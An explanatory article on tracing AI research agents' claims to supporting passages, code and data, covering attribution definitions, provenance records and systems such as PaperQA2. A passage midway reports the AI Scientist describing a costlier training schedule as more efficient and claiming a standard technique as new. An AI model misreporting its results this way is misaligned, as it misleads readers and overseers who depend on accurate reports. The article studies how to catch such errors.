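# Tracing the Claims of AI Research Agents to Their Sources: Citations, Code and the Origin of Ideas

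## What it means to trace a claim in an agent's report

An AI research agent uses a language model to search the scientific literature, analyze data, or both, and then writes up the result. The output looks like an ordinary scientific report, with findings, figures and references. Tracing a claim in such a report means finding what it is based on, which could be a paragraph in a paper, a table of measurements or a few lines of code.

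Tracing matters more as writing becomes easier. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that an agent can produce a fluent report in minutes, and that the main work for a careful reader is then finding which passage supports which sentence. Some agents, including Kosmos, try to save the reader that work by linking each statement to either a paper or the code that produced it. The value of such a link depends on what it connects, and readers can easily overestimate it.

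### From a question to a report

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of research. This includes a program that only reviews literature as well as one that goes from an idea to a manuscript.

In the longer version, a language model first breaks the question into smaller tasks. For tasks that need literature, it writes search queries, and a retrieval system returns papers or pieces of papers. Many retrieval systems convert the query and each piece of text into separate lists of numbers (embeddings) and return the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A passage is a stretch of a source document that the system retrieved and showed to the model. The model then writes notes on the passages.

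For tasks that need data, the model writes code. A sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment, runs the code and returns any error messages, and the model revises the code until it works or the agent stops. Each run leaves artifacts, which are files such as code, logs, notebooks and tables of results. In the writing stage, the model turns notes, passages and artifacts into a draft. Many agents add a review stage, in which a model criticises the draft. Rasheed and colleagues warn that the reviewing model often works from the same record as the writing model, so it tends to check whether the draft is internally consistent and to miss mistakes made at the planning stage.

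The finished report consists of claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can check as true or false, so a long sentence may contain several. A citation is the agent's assertion that a particular source supports a claim. Provenance, a broader term, is the record of what a claim came from and the steps that led to it.

### An invented report

The following example is invented, including its paper, data and figures. A user gives an agent two files, one with the yields of 212 wheat trials and one with weather readings, and asks how warm nights affect the harvest. The agent's report has four sentences.

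> Warm nights shorten the period in which wheat grains fill. Across 212 field trials, yields were 4.1 per cent lower for each extra degree of average night temperature. Shorter grain filling therefore probably accounts for much of the yield that wheat loses to warm nights. Varieties that flower two weeks earlier may escape most of that loss.

The grain-filling sentence comes from a passage in a greenhouse study: "Night temperatures above 20 °C shortened grain filling in all six wheat varieties, by four to seven days." The yield figure comes from a script that ran a regression (a standard way of fitting a line through data) and saved the result. The script also fitted a line for daytime temperature and got 2.6 per cent.

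| Sentence | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grain filling | From the literature | A passage from which a reader would conclude that warm nights shorten grain filling in wheat |
| Yield figure | Number from an analysis | The data, the code and the run that produced 4.1, and a check that 4.1 belongs to night temperature and to all 212 trials |
| Conclusion | Combination of the two | Both of the above, plus the reasoning that joins them |
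| Early flowering | New hypothesis | A record of how the agent arrived at the idea; only a new trial could show whether it is true |

The conclusion is the sentence a reader is most likely to leave unchecked. Even if the linked greenhouse passage is accurate and the linked regression is correct, the conclusion may not follow, because the trials with warm nights might also have been the dry ones.

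### Four questions about a link

A reader can ask four questions about any link between a claim and a source, and a yes to one does not answer the others. The questions are whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the model used it when writing the claim, and whether it explains where the idea came from.

Whether a cited work exists is the easiest question to settle, since a catalogue search is usually enough. A hallucinated reference cites a work that does not exist, often with a plausible title and real-sounding authors. Rasheed and colleagues note that such references have appeared even in papers at leading venues.

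A source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. It supports the claim if someone who read the cited evidence would conclude that the claim follows from it. Rasheed and colleagues give the case of ChemCrow, an agent for chemistry, which planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to real papers on the right subject that had used different catalysts or starting materials. The wheat report would contain the same kind of error if the greenhouse study had used rice. Rasheed and colleagues trace this error to retrieval by embedding, which measures only closeness in subject. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" therefore returns papers about X and Y whether they confirm the effect or refute it. They also call the problem a mathematical incompatibility that larger models cannot fix. That seems true of the retrieval step but too strong overall, because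 the model still processes the passage afterwards and may well detect that it reports the opposite.

A source can support a claim without having been used to write it. Suppose the model wrote the grain-filling sentence from what it had learned in training, and the agent then searched for a paper to cite. The greenhouse passage fully supports the sentence but played no part in producing it. A citation is faithful if the model actually drew on the source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats support and use as independent, since a passage can support a claim that no agent retrieved it for, and an agent can act on information that justifies nothing. Faithfulness may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether warm nights shorten grain filling, but it should matter a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the agent would have written the same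 sentence if the paper had found the opposite.

The origin of an idea is a separate question from which sources the model used to write it up. Even if the model drew on a passage about early-flowering wheat when it wrote the last sentence of the report, the agent may still have reached that hypothesis by enumeration, in which the model lists many candidate ideas and the agent then filters them. The passage may only have helped phrase the idea that was selected. Rasheed and colleagues describe a related failure in The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that takes research from idea to manuscript. It presented micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent as its own contribution, although this is a standard technique for training neural networks. Its keyword searches had not connected the idea with the names under which it was already known. A complete list of the search results would have been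 accurate, but it would not have shown readers that the technique already existed.

### Attributable to identified sources

The best-known formal account of support is in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which defines when a sentence is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. The definition centers on whether a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the statement "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* is the sentence and *P* is some parts of a body of documents.

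The test only works on a sentence that has a clear meaning by itself. Their example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system answers that he was 25 years old. Nobody can check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who and when. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" will not do, because everyone who lives long enough is 25 at some point. Rashkin and colleagues therefore replace the sentence with its explicature, a paraphrase that means the same thing but needs no surrounding text: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." In full, a sentence in its context is AIS if four conditions hold:

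1. The system provides the parts *P* along with the sentence.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning in its context.
3. Its explicature is a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a hearer can interpret once the time is fixed.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*", followed by the explicature.

A source can support a claim without containing it word for word. A paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date and the month of the album's release is enough for the claim about his age, since the hearer can do the subtraction. *P* can also be a table, as Rashkin and colleagues applied the test to descriptions of tables too. But they told their annotators to reject any output that left out important context or changed even slight details.

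In the wheat report, the grain-filling sentence passes. The yield figure also passes when checked against the saved results, provided they are labelled clearly enough to tell night from day. The conclusion should fail, because neither the passage nor the regression indicates how much of the loss comes from shorter grain filling. The flowering hypothesis fails too, but that is not a fault, because it would not be new if a source already stated it.

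Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the quality of the source and the truth of the claim from AIS, so a sentence that faithfully repeats a badly run greenhouse study is fully attributable. The definition also doesn't require the agent to have used the source. The system must provide *P* along with the sentence, and a passage that the agent found afterwards meets that requirement as well as one that the model worked from. Attribution also depends on a "chosen level of confidence". Similarly, Wang and colleagues define evidence as supporting a claim if it raises the warrant for the claim above a threshold that the checkers fixed in advance. Two checkers with different thresholds can disagree about the same link without either making a mistake.

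### The provenance record for the yield figure

AIS compares a claim with a source but does not cover how the source was made. For a number that the agent computed itself, that history is most of what a reader wants. The usual vocabulary for describing it comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. *PROV-DM* describes how something was made in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or even an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word is broader here than in "research agent".

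W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) shows the vocabulary at work. A blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She retrieves the record and works backwards from the chart to the step that drew it, from there to figures that someone had grouped by region, and from those to a government dataset. She also learns that one man, Derek, was responsible for both steps. A record for the 4.1 per cent, in the same notation, could look like this:

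```
entity(yields)
entity(weather)
entity(script)
entity(nightSlope)
entity(passage)
entity(yieldSentence)
activity(regression)
activity(writing)
agent(researchAgent)
agent(user)

used(regression, yields)
used(regression, weather)
wasGeneratedBy(nightSlope, regression, -)
used(writing, nightSlope)
used(writing, passage)
wasGeneratedBy(yieldSentence, writing, -)
wasDerivedFrom(yieldSentence, nightSlope)
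wasAssociatedWith(regression, researchAgent, script)
actedOnBehalfOf(researchAgent, user)
```

A reader who doubts the figure can trace it back from `yieldSentence` to `nightSlope`, then to the regression, and then to the two files. The script appears as the plan the research agent followed when it ran the regression. The dashes stand for times nobody filled in.

The line with `wasDerivedFrom` is needed even though the record already shows that the writing step used the slope and produced the sentence. The writing step also used the greenhouse passage, and the yield figure does not come from that passage. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. The painting does not derive from that paint, although the painter used it in the same activity. Using one thing and producing another is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, so a person or program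 has to assert the derivation. The standard leaves open how they decide that one took place.

The word "used" also means less in this notation than in ordinary speech. It records that a step began to use an entity, which in an agent's record usually means that the software supplied the passage to the model. Wang and colleagues use the term "dependence" for a separate relation, in which the model would have written something different without the passage. To establish dependence, someone has to rerun the step with the passage removed or changed.

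PROV has no relation for support. Wang and colleagues compared it with the nine relations they consider necessary for tracing agents, and found that only "support" and "contradict" had no counterpart, because both require comparing contents. If the model had miscopied the slope and written "41 per cent", every line of the record above would still be true.

### Why a log of actions is not a link

Most agents keep a log of events in the order they happened. For the wheat report, it would contain the search, the retrieved passages, the script run, the saved results and the final text. This log is useful, but a reader still couldn't tell from it which of ten retrieved passages was supposed to support the grain-filling sentence, because the order of events doesn't show which ones depended on which.

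Wang and colleagues argue that a more detailed log would not solve this, because logging can't capture every kind of link. The software around the model can automatically record which files a step received or produced. However detailed the log, it won't show whether a source supports a claim, because a person or a model has to read both and judge. A citation is a weaker link still, since it is only the agent's own report. Separating citation from support lets them define two errors precisely. A citation error occurs when the agent cites a source that, in a checker's judgement, does not support the claim. An attribution gap occurs when a source supports the claim but the agent did not cite it. They advise anyone building an auditable agent to log at the level of steps, and to put the remaining resources into the ability to rerun steps and a fixed procedure for judging support.

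Rasheed and colleagues recount an independent evaluation in which the AI Scientist was asked to reduce the computing resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its new training schedule raised accuracy, but needed 23 per cent more computation and 18 per cent more time. The manuscript still reported improved training efficiency. The logs contained the code and the results, yet the evaluators needed hours to work out what had gone wrong, because nothing connected the word "efficiency" to the measurements it was supposed to summarise. Rasheed and colleagues take this as proof that logs are not enough. That is fair, but the logs also made it possible to catch the error. If the claim had been linked to the measurements of computation and time, a reader could have seen the contradiction in about a minute.

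Outside readers often lack even the log. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing and machine learning, and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. At least 11 of the 24 had therefore released code but neither seeds nor traces. A reader trying to rebuild the missing links by hand for one of these systems would have its code but no record of the run that produced the report. The sample is small and covers only what is public.

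## Citing a passage for each sentence drawn from the literature

The first sentence of the wheat report, on warm nights and grain filling, needs a link to a passage in a paper. A system can make that link before, during or after writing the sentence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for generating text with evidence, found that among methods that use outside evidence, 58 per cent retrieve it before the model writes and 18 per cent look for it afterwards.

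PaperQA2 retrieves passages before it writes an answer. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published it in 2024, and Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, now maintains its documentation. PaperQA2's prompts and most of its code are public, so readers can follow a citation through every step.

### From a question to a page reference

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2 as a set of four tools and a language model that chooses which one to use next. The tools search for papers, gather evidence, follow citations and write the answer.

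The model starts the search by writing a keyword query, which for the wheat report might be "night temperature wheat grain filling 2000-2026". A service such as Semantic Scholar, an online index of scientific papers, returns a list of candidates, twelve by default. PaperQA2 skips any paper whose full text it cannot obtain. If the greenhouse study were behind a paywall, the report would have to cite another source, even if none were as good.

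The software then converts the papers to plain text and splits it into pieces. In the 2024 work a standard piece was 2,250 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 words (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighbouring pieces overlap by 750 characters, so a sentence cut off at the end of one usually appears whole in the next. The software stores the page numbers with each piece and later uses them in the citation.

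To gather evidence, the software first ranks the pieces by how close their embeddings are to the question's and keeps the top ones, 30 in most of the 2024 tests. A language model then processes each piece separately, together with the question. It returns a short summary of whatever in the piece bears on the question, and a relevance score out of 10. Skarlinski and colleagues call this reranking and contextual summarisation. The same page of the greenhouse study would produce a different summary if the question were about watering. For the grain-filling question, the model might give the right piece a score of 9 and return this:

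> In a greenhouse trial of six wheat varieties, nights above 20 °C shortened grain filling by four to seven days.

Accuracy fell significantly when Skarlinski and colleagues removed this step. But the step only helps if the summarising model is good enough. PaperQA2 did worse with summaries written by GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B than with no summaries.

The citation tool starts from the papers whose summaries scored 8 or more. It collects the works that these papers cite and the works that cite them, and keeps those linked to at least a third of the starting papers, rounded up. In one example with six starting papers, a work therefore needed links to two of them. The tool found one work that four of the papers cited, five that three cited, 29 that two cited and 428 that only one cited, so it dropped the 428. Because it keeps at most twelve works, it took the first six and the six most-cited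 of the 29. This is a sensible way to find the central papers on a subject, but it disadvantages recent studies that few papers have cited yet.

Finally, the best summaries go into a prompt for the answer, 15 of them in most of the tests. The prompt tells the model to write only from these summaries, to reply that it cannot answer if they are insufficient, and to end its sentences with the keys of the sources that support them. A key consists of an author, a year, a word from the title and a page range. The wheat sentence, with an invented key, would come out like this:

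> Warm nights shorten the period in which wheat grains fill (Marsh2016Night pages 4-5).

The model can also search again. *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), an engineering blog post about PaperQA2, describes a question about a protein called mSandy2. The model's very specific first query found one paper with two useful pieces of evidence. A broader query then added two papers and four more pieces. On average, PaperQA2 made 1.26 searches per question.

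### Metadata and retraction checks

A page range is useful only if the citation key identifies the right paper. Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2*, the system's current documentation, describes how a language model infers each file's title and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) from its text. The software then gets the authors, journal and citation count from services such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and checks whether the paper has a retraction notice.

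Mistakes can happen at either step. The lookup needs a nearly exact title, and different papers sometimes have the same title. Until a fix in December 2025, the software could also give a paper and its supplementary file the same identifier. A user who already knows what is in the folder can avoid the guesswork by supplying a table of file names, titles and DOIs.

The retraction check assesses the quality of the source, which the test for support leaves out. In *Introducing PaperQA3*, which announces PaperQA2's successor, White, Braza and colleagues (2026) say that their agent also checks for predatory journals, which charge authors for publication without proper review. They pass this information to the model and claim that it makes the model less inclined to believe every source. That seems plausible, but they report no measurement of it. No such check can help with a bad paper that nobody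 has retracted yet.

### LitQA2 and the 2024 results

FutureHouse tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote from recent biology papers. The questions ask about obscure findings, and each answer had to be in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. If only one paper contains the answer, a program can check the source by comparing the DOI the system cited with the DOI the question writer recorded. Skarlinski and colleagues call the share of matches "recall". This differs from citation recall, which is the share of sentences that their citations fully support.

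Every question also had the option "insufficient information". Precision is the share of answered questions that the system got right, and accuracy is the share of all questions that it got right. The human results come from nine people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had about a week, could use the internet and journals available through their institutions, and earned more for correct answers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* also reports the figures for the first PaperQA.

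| | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 85.2% | 66.0% |
| Human experts | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| First version of PaperQA | 76.5% | 36.7% |

Accuracy is roughly precision multiplied by the share of questions answered. PaperQA2 had a precision of 0.852 and chose "insufficient information" for 21.9 per cent of questions, which gives 0.852 × 0.781, or about 0.67, close to the accuracy it achieved. The human figures imply that people answered about 92 per cent of the questions. PaperQA2's lead in precision may therefore come partly from declining more often, and it got no more questions right overall than people did. Declining more often is still worthwhile in a research report, where a gap usually does less harm than an incorrect sentence with a citation.

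A matching DOI shows that the system found the right paper, but not that the page range is right or that the sentence follows from the passage. Another of FutureHouse's tests comes closer to checking whether citations support the sentences they are attached to. WikiCrow, a program built on PaperQA2, wrote 240 articles about human genes, and experts graded statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which were which. They found that 13.5 per cent of WikiCrow's statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9 per cent of Wikipedia's.

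The LitQA2 scores are now mostly of historical interest. PaperQA2 ran on models such as GPT-4-Turbo, and many of the questions have since become easy to find. *Aviary* (2024), which turned PaperQA2 into a training environment for other agents, reports that 199 of the 248 questions are public and 49 were held back. In a later round of human tests, several people scored above 90 per cent because websites had copied questions from GitHub and a Google search returned them. LitQA2 is still used. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gave its model PaperQA2 as a search tool, loaded with all the papers in the LitQA2 dataset. This is much easier than searching the whole literature, and the score reflects the search tool as well as the model.

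### When the page is right and the summary is wrong

In the 2024 design, the model that writes the answer receives the summaries but not the passages. Software copies the page numbers from step to step, but a language model rewrites the content, so the page reference can be correct even when the summary is wrong.

Suppose the summary of the greenhouse study had been "Warm nights shortened grain filling in wheat by four to seven days." This omits the 20 °C threshold, the six varieties and the greenhouse. From this summary, the model could easily write that even slightly warm nights shorten grain filling in every variety, and cite pages 4-5. A reader who turned to those pages would find the same subject and the same figure of four to seven days, and might well not notice that the claim is broader than the passage supports.

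FutureHouse found errors of this kind in its own output. In February 2024, the team checked 40 gene articles and found nine problems, as Skarlinski and colleagues recount in the blog post. In six, the system mixed up gene names between the summary and the answer, so a passage about one gene became a sentence about another. Two came from misread tables, and one from treating a reference list as part of the article.

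The team then had the summarising model record the gene's name in a separate field, which went to the writing model with the summary. In the next evaluation, two of 171 statements had mixed-up names. Skarlinski and colleagues present this as a drop from 6 in 40, but the earlier figure counts articles, each of which contains many statements, so the two rates aren't comparable. The fix probably helped, since it deals directly with the cause, but it only protects details that someone thought to put in a field. For the wheat report, someone would have to decide in advance to include a field for temperature thresholds.

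The prompt includes a warning that the summaries the writing model works from may be inaccurate, but the model can't do much about this without the passages. A human checker can do more, because PaperQA2 returns the summaries along with the answer. Comparing the passage with the summary, and then the summary with the sentence, would show which step dropped the 20 °C.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

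By December 2025 PaperQA2 could process figures, tables and equations. The summarising model now receives the images that belong to a piece of text, but its summary is still only text. A value that the model reads off a graph therefore reaches the writer as indirectly as a sentence does, and is harder for the reader to check. A model also writes an extra caption for each figure to make it easier to find. The software uses these captions only for searching and keeps them apart from the source text, so an invented caption shouldn't end up as evidence.

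The current default settings are also lower than those of 2024. Edison Scientific lists defaults of ten pieces to summarise, about 100 words per summary, and five summaries for the final answer. The builders recommended more than 15 pieces in 2024, so raising that setting makes sense for anyone who cares more about accuracy than cost.

PaperQA3 followed in February 2026. It runs Edison's literature agent and the literature searches in Kosmos. The model can now open documents, read individual pieces, look at figures, and decide when to answer. This should reduce the trouble with summaries, because the model can check a summary against the text, but it has to identify the summary as doubtful first. White and colleagues illustrate the new version by asking how much the accuracy of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures, suffered without one well-known component. The paper's text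 did not mention this, but the agent found a figure that showed it and estimated the effect from that.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduces LitQA3, a successor to LitQA2 with 168 questions, most of them new. The questions are not multiple choice, so the system has to write out its answers. LitQA3 is part of a set of more than 1,900 biology tasks. Frontier models did worst when they had to find the right paper and then the right figure, table or supplement in it. They were much better at reading a figure they had been given. To cite anything more precise than a paper, an agent has to be able to find the relevant part of it.

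White and colleagues report that the new literature agent was 15 to 45 per cent more accurate than PaperQA2 on the parts of LABBench2 they tested. A slower version gained about seven points more and beat GPT-5.2 Pro. Edison built both the agent and the benchmark, and the newer agent ran on better models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the design. The scores also measure whether answers are correct, and an agent can give a correct answer with a bad citation.

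### Selecting quotations first

*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free service from the Allen Institute for AI that copies out quotations before it writes anything. It retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, and a ranking model keeps the best 50. A language model goes through these one paper at a time and extracts the exact words that help answer the question. It then plans the report's sections, assigns quotations to each, and writes the sections in order. Readers can click on many of the citations to see the excerpt.

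With this design, the writing model would receive the greenhouse study's own sentence, including the 20 °C. A program could also check the quotation by searching for it in the paper, which isn't possible with a summary. Quotations can still mislead, because the system joins the extracts from a paper with ellipses. If the next sentence of the greenhouse study had said that the effect vanished in well-watered plants, the extracts might omit it.

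The first version could write only from the quotations, so when the search went badly, it discussed whatever quotations it had and did not answer the question. Singh and colleagues therefore let the model fill gaps from its training and told it to cite such material as "LLM Memory". This is better than citing a loosely related paper because the reader learns that there is no passage to check, though it still depends on the model applying the label.

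Singh and colleagues compared several systems on 100 computer science questions, using a score based on citation recall and citation precision. Scholar QA scored 52.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48.1 with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the newer model wrote better answers. PaperQA2 scored 25.3. This large gap should be read with some caution because Scholar QA's builders ran the test, they had to replace PaperQA2's paper search with theirs, and PaperQA2's designers had tuned it on biology. GPT-4o was the judge, and a different version of it gave different scores but the same ranking.

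Quotations are better when the exact wording matters, as with definitions, thresholds and disputed findings, or when the reader intends to check many citations. A summary works better when no single quotation would be enough because the evidence is spread over several paragraphs or sits in a table.

### Citation features from a model provider

The model provider's own software can do some of this work. Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, describes a feature of its Claude models in which a developer sends documents along with a question. The software splits plain text into sentences and returns the response in blocks, each of which can hold a claim and a list of citations. A citation locates the cited passage by character position in plain text and by page number in a PDF.

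Anthropic explains that, with its citation feature, the model writes citations in a fixed format, and software turns them into a location and the cited text. Because the model doesn't retype the quotation, it can't misquote it. Anthropic also states that the feature never returns a citation to a document or location that the developer did not provide. This part of the output therefore cannot contain an invented reference. Anthropic says that in its own tests the feature had better recall and precision than asking for citations in a prompt.

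None of this guarantees that the cited sentence supports the claim, or that there is a citation at all. Anthropic tells developers who extract values from documents to check that each value has at least one citation, because the system does not ensure it. The feature cannot cite images in PDFs. Its page ranges are easy to misread because they exclude the last number. A citation from page 4 to page 5 covers only page 4, whereas a reader would take PaperQA2's "pages 4-5" to mean both.

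This is probably the best option for someone who already has the documents, such as a folder of trial reports. It does not search for papers, so a research agent has to do that separately. The agent could search the way PaperQA2 does, then give the writing model the original passages with this feature switched on. That would remove the summaries but lengthen the prompt. Five standard pieces in the 2024 version total 11,250 tokens, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for five summaries.

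### Writing first and searching afterwards

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) starts with a finished text and looks for evidence to attach to it. A language model writes questions that cover each part of the text. For each question, the system runs a Google search, splits the top five pages into four-sentence extracts and keeps the most relevant one. The model then checks whether the text and the extract imply the same answer. If they don't, it corrects the text with as few changes as possible. In one example, the model changed the interval at which airflow switches between the nostrils from 45 minutes to about two hours, based on an article the search had found. The output includes up to five extracts as evidence.

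An editing system could make every sentence attributable by replacing the text with a web page, so Gao and colleagues measured both how many sentences a reader could attribute to the evidence and how much of the original survived. On answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of attributable sentences from 35.4 to 43.4 per cent, and 90 per cent of the texts kept their original meaning. An earlier system, EFEC, reached 48.3 per cent but kept the meaning of only 16 per cent of the texts, often because it cut them down to one sentence. More than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR edited them, and RARR tends not to remove claims it cannot support.

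Searching for sources after writing also makes it easy to find only those that agree with the text. One text stated that California produces the most peaches in the United States. When Gao and colleagues used that sentence as the search query, they found an article that repeated it. When they searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article that named South Carolina. For the wheat report, a search for "warm nights shorten grain filling in wheat" would likewise mostly return papers that say so, so an agent should instead ask how night temperature affects grain filling.

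RARR also corrected sentences without revising the statements that depended on them. One text contained the argument that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but didn't change the conclusion. In the wheat report, correcting the grain-filling sentence would likewise leave the third sentence, which depends on it, unchanged.

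Later methods search more than once or add a separate step to correct citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. On ALCE, a set of general questions, the best method for citing afterwards included 75 per cent of the known correct sources, while the best method for citing during writing included 37 per cent. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, citing during writing had a correctness score of 94 per cent but included only 27 per cent of the sources. Citing afterwards had a correctness score of 75 per cent and included 74 per cent of the sources. On scientific text, the two approaches performed almost the same.

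Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing for high-stakes work, but this seems too broad. Nearly all their tests used one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be much better at writing and citing together. Giving the model a search system also made more difference than whether it cited during or after writing. On FEVER, search raised correctness from 27 to 77 per cent when the model cited while writing.

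Citing afterwards is the obvious method for a text that already exists, such as a draft by a person or by a model that had no search tool. It is also a useful second check on an agent's report. But it is a poor way to find out what the agent worked from, since the model wrote the sentence before the search found the paper. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another way of citing afterwards, which traces sources through signals inside the model and so needs access to its internals.

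### How precise a citation should be

Depending on the system, a reader who checks the grain-filling sentence may have to read a whole paper or only one line of it.

| Unit | What the reader has to check | What the system has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The whole paper | A correct title or DOI |
| Page range | Usually a page or two | Page numbers, from the PDF through to the answer |
| Passage | From four sentences in RARR to about 1,500 words in PaperQA2 | The text of the passage and where it came from |
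| Sentence | One sentence, plus enough around it to understand it | An exact position or a word-for-word quotation |

A page number works in any copy of the same PDF, while a character position works only in the exact text that the software extracted, so the reader needs a program to show the place. A citation to a single sentence can also be too narrow. The greenhouse sentence gives the result, but the number of plants is elsewhere in the paper.

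*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that forcing models to cite single sentences lowered the quality of their citations, while their answers stayed about as correct. Citation quality fell most for the larger models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.547 at a coarser setting and 0.536 with single sentences, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama dropped from 0.677 to 0.398. A likely reason is that a claim often rests on several sentences together, so the model has to pick one or list them all.

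It is still unclear how much time finer citations save readers. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* proposes to measure how long people take to make each check and how often they get it right. Until someone does this, the rule that every sentence should cite a sentence in its source rests mainly on intuition.

Citations in the same report may not all need the same precision. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), a study of peer reviewers in AI and human-computer interaction, found that reviewers consider some citations more important than others and put more effort into checking some of them. An agent could give a page range for background and a quotation for any sentence that a conclusion depends on. In the wheat report, it would support the grain-filling sentence with a quotation that includes the 20 °C figure.

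## Recording which code and data produced each number

The evidence for the wheat report's second sentence, that yields were 4.1 per cent lower for each extra degree of night temperature, is one run of one script on two data files, not a passage in a paper. Such numbers matter more as agents do more of their work in code. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kosmos now works mainly by writing and running code. To check such a number, a reader has to trace it back to the data, and each step depends on something the agent stored at the time.

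### From the sentence back to the data

Suppose these are the important lines of the agent's script, `analysis.py`. The weather file gives temperatures in Fahrenheit.

```
12  weather["night"] = (weather["night"] - 32) * 5 / 9
13  weather["day"] = (weather["day"] - 32) * 5 / 9
16  trials = yields.merge(weather, on="trial_id")
21  night = fit_line(trials["night"], log(trials["yield"]))
22  day = fit_line(trials["day"], log(trials["yield"]))
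27  save("results.json", night=night.slope, day=day.slope, trials=len(trials))
```

The run leaves a small results file:

```
{"night": -0.0419, "day": -0.0263, "trials": 212}
```

The figure 4.1 does not appear in this file. The script fits its line to the logarithm of yield, so someone has to convert the slope using 100 × (1 − e^−0.0419), which gives 4.1. The formula is part of the trace because a writer who only moved the slope's decimal point would get 4.2.

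The reader follows the formula to the entry `night` in `results.json`, which line 21 calculated and line 27 saved. Line 21 used a table that line 16 had built by matching each trial with its weather readings, after line 12 had converted the night temperatures to Celsius. The original data came from the user's two files.

### What the agent has to store

Each item in the table below rules out a different reason to doubt a result. A random seed is a number that makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, so if the file changes, the fingerprint changes too.

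| Item | In the wheat example | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | `analysis.py` exactly as it ran | Whether someone edited line 21 after the run |
| Input data | Copies of both files, or fingerprints of them | Whether the run used the files the user supplied |
| Parameters | Settings chosen for the run, such as the fewest night readings a trial may have | Which trials the run left out |
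| Random seed | None for the line itself, but one for a margin of error that comes from random samples of the trials | Whether a different margin on a second run is chance or a mistake |
| Software environment | The versions of Python and its libraries | Whether a different result comes from the code or from a newer library |
| Output file | `results.json` as the run left it | Whether that run ever produced −0.0419 |
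| Position of the value | The entry `night` | Whether 4.1 describes nights or days |

*Ten simple rules for writing and sharing computational analyses in Jupyter Notebooks* adds an explanation, for human readers, of how these pieces fit together. Programs such as MLflow and DVC already track code, data and artifacts across runs, as Rasheed and colleagues note, so an agent's developers can build on them.

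The software environment is easy to neglect. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to rerun 15,817 notebooks whose creators had listed the libraries they needed. The listed libraries installed successfully for 10,388 of them. Only 1,203 of those ran to the end, and 879 gave the same results as before. Samuel and Mietchen attribute most of the failures to poorly documented dependencies. They couldn't check the numbers in most of these notebooks because the code didn't run to the end.

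Unrecorded random seeds cause a milder problem. *MLDev* (2021) cites a study in which nearly 40 per cent of notebooks used random numbers and gave different results from the published ones when rerun. Without the seed, a reader has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

The instructions that led the agent to write the script cannot replace a stored copy of the script itself. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a model may make different choices when someone repeats the same steps. A second run of the agent might fit a different line or leave out ten trials, so the reader would learn little about where 4.1 came from.

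### Numbers that a notebook's code does not produce

Many analyses are written in notebooks, documents that combine blocks of code, called cells, with the output of each block. In Jupyter, the best-known notebook program, a user can run the cells in any order and as often as they like. Variables stay in memory between runs, so a notebook can display a number that its own code would not produce.

Suppose the agent had worked in a notebook and had run the cell with line 12 twice while fixing an error. The second run would convert temperatures already in Celsius as if they were in Fahrenheit. A real difference of one degree would count as five-ninths of a degree, so the slope would steepen from −0.0419 to −0.0754. The report would give a loss of 7.3 per cent, and a reader who followed the link would find that wrong result under correct code.

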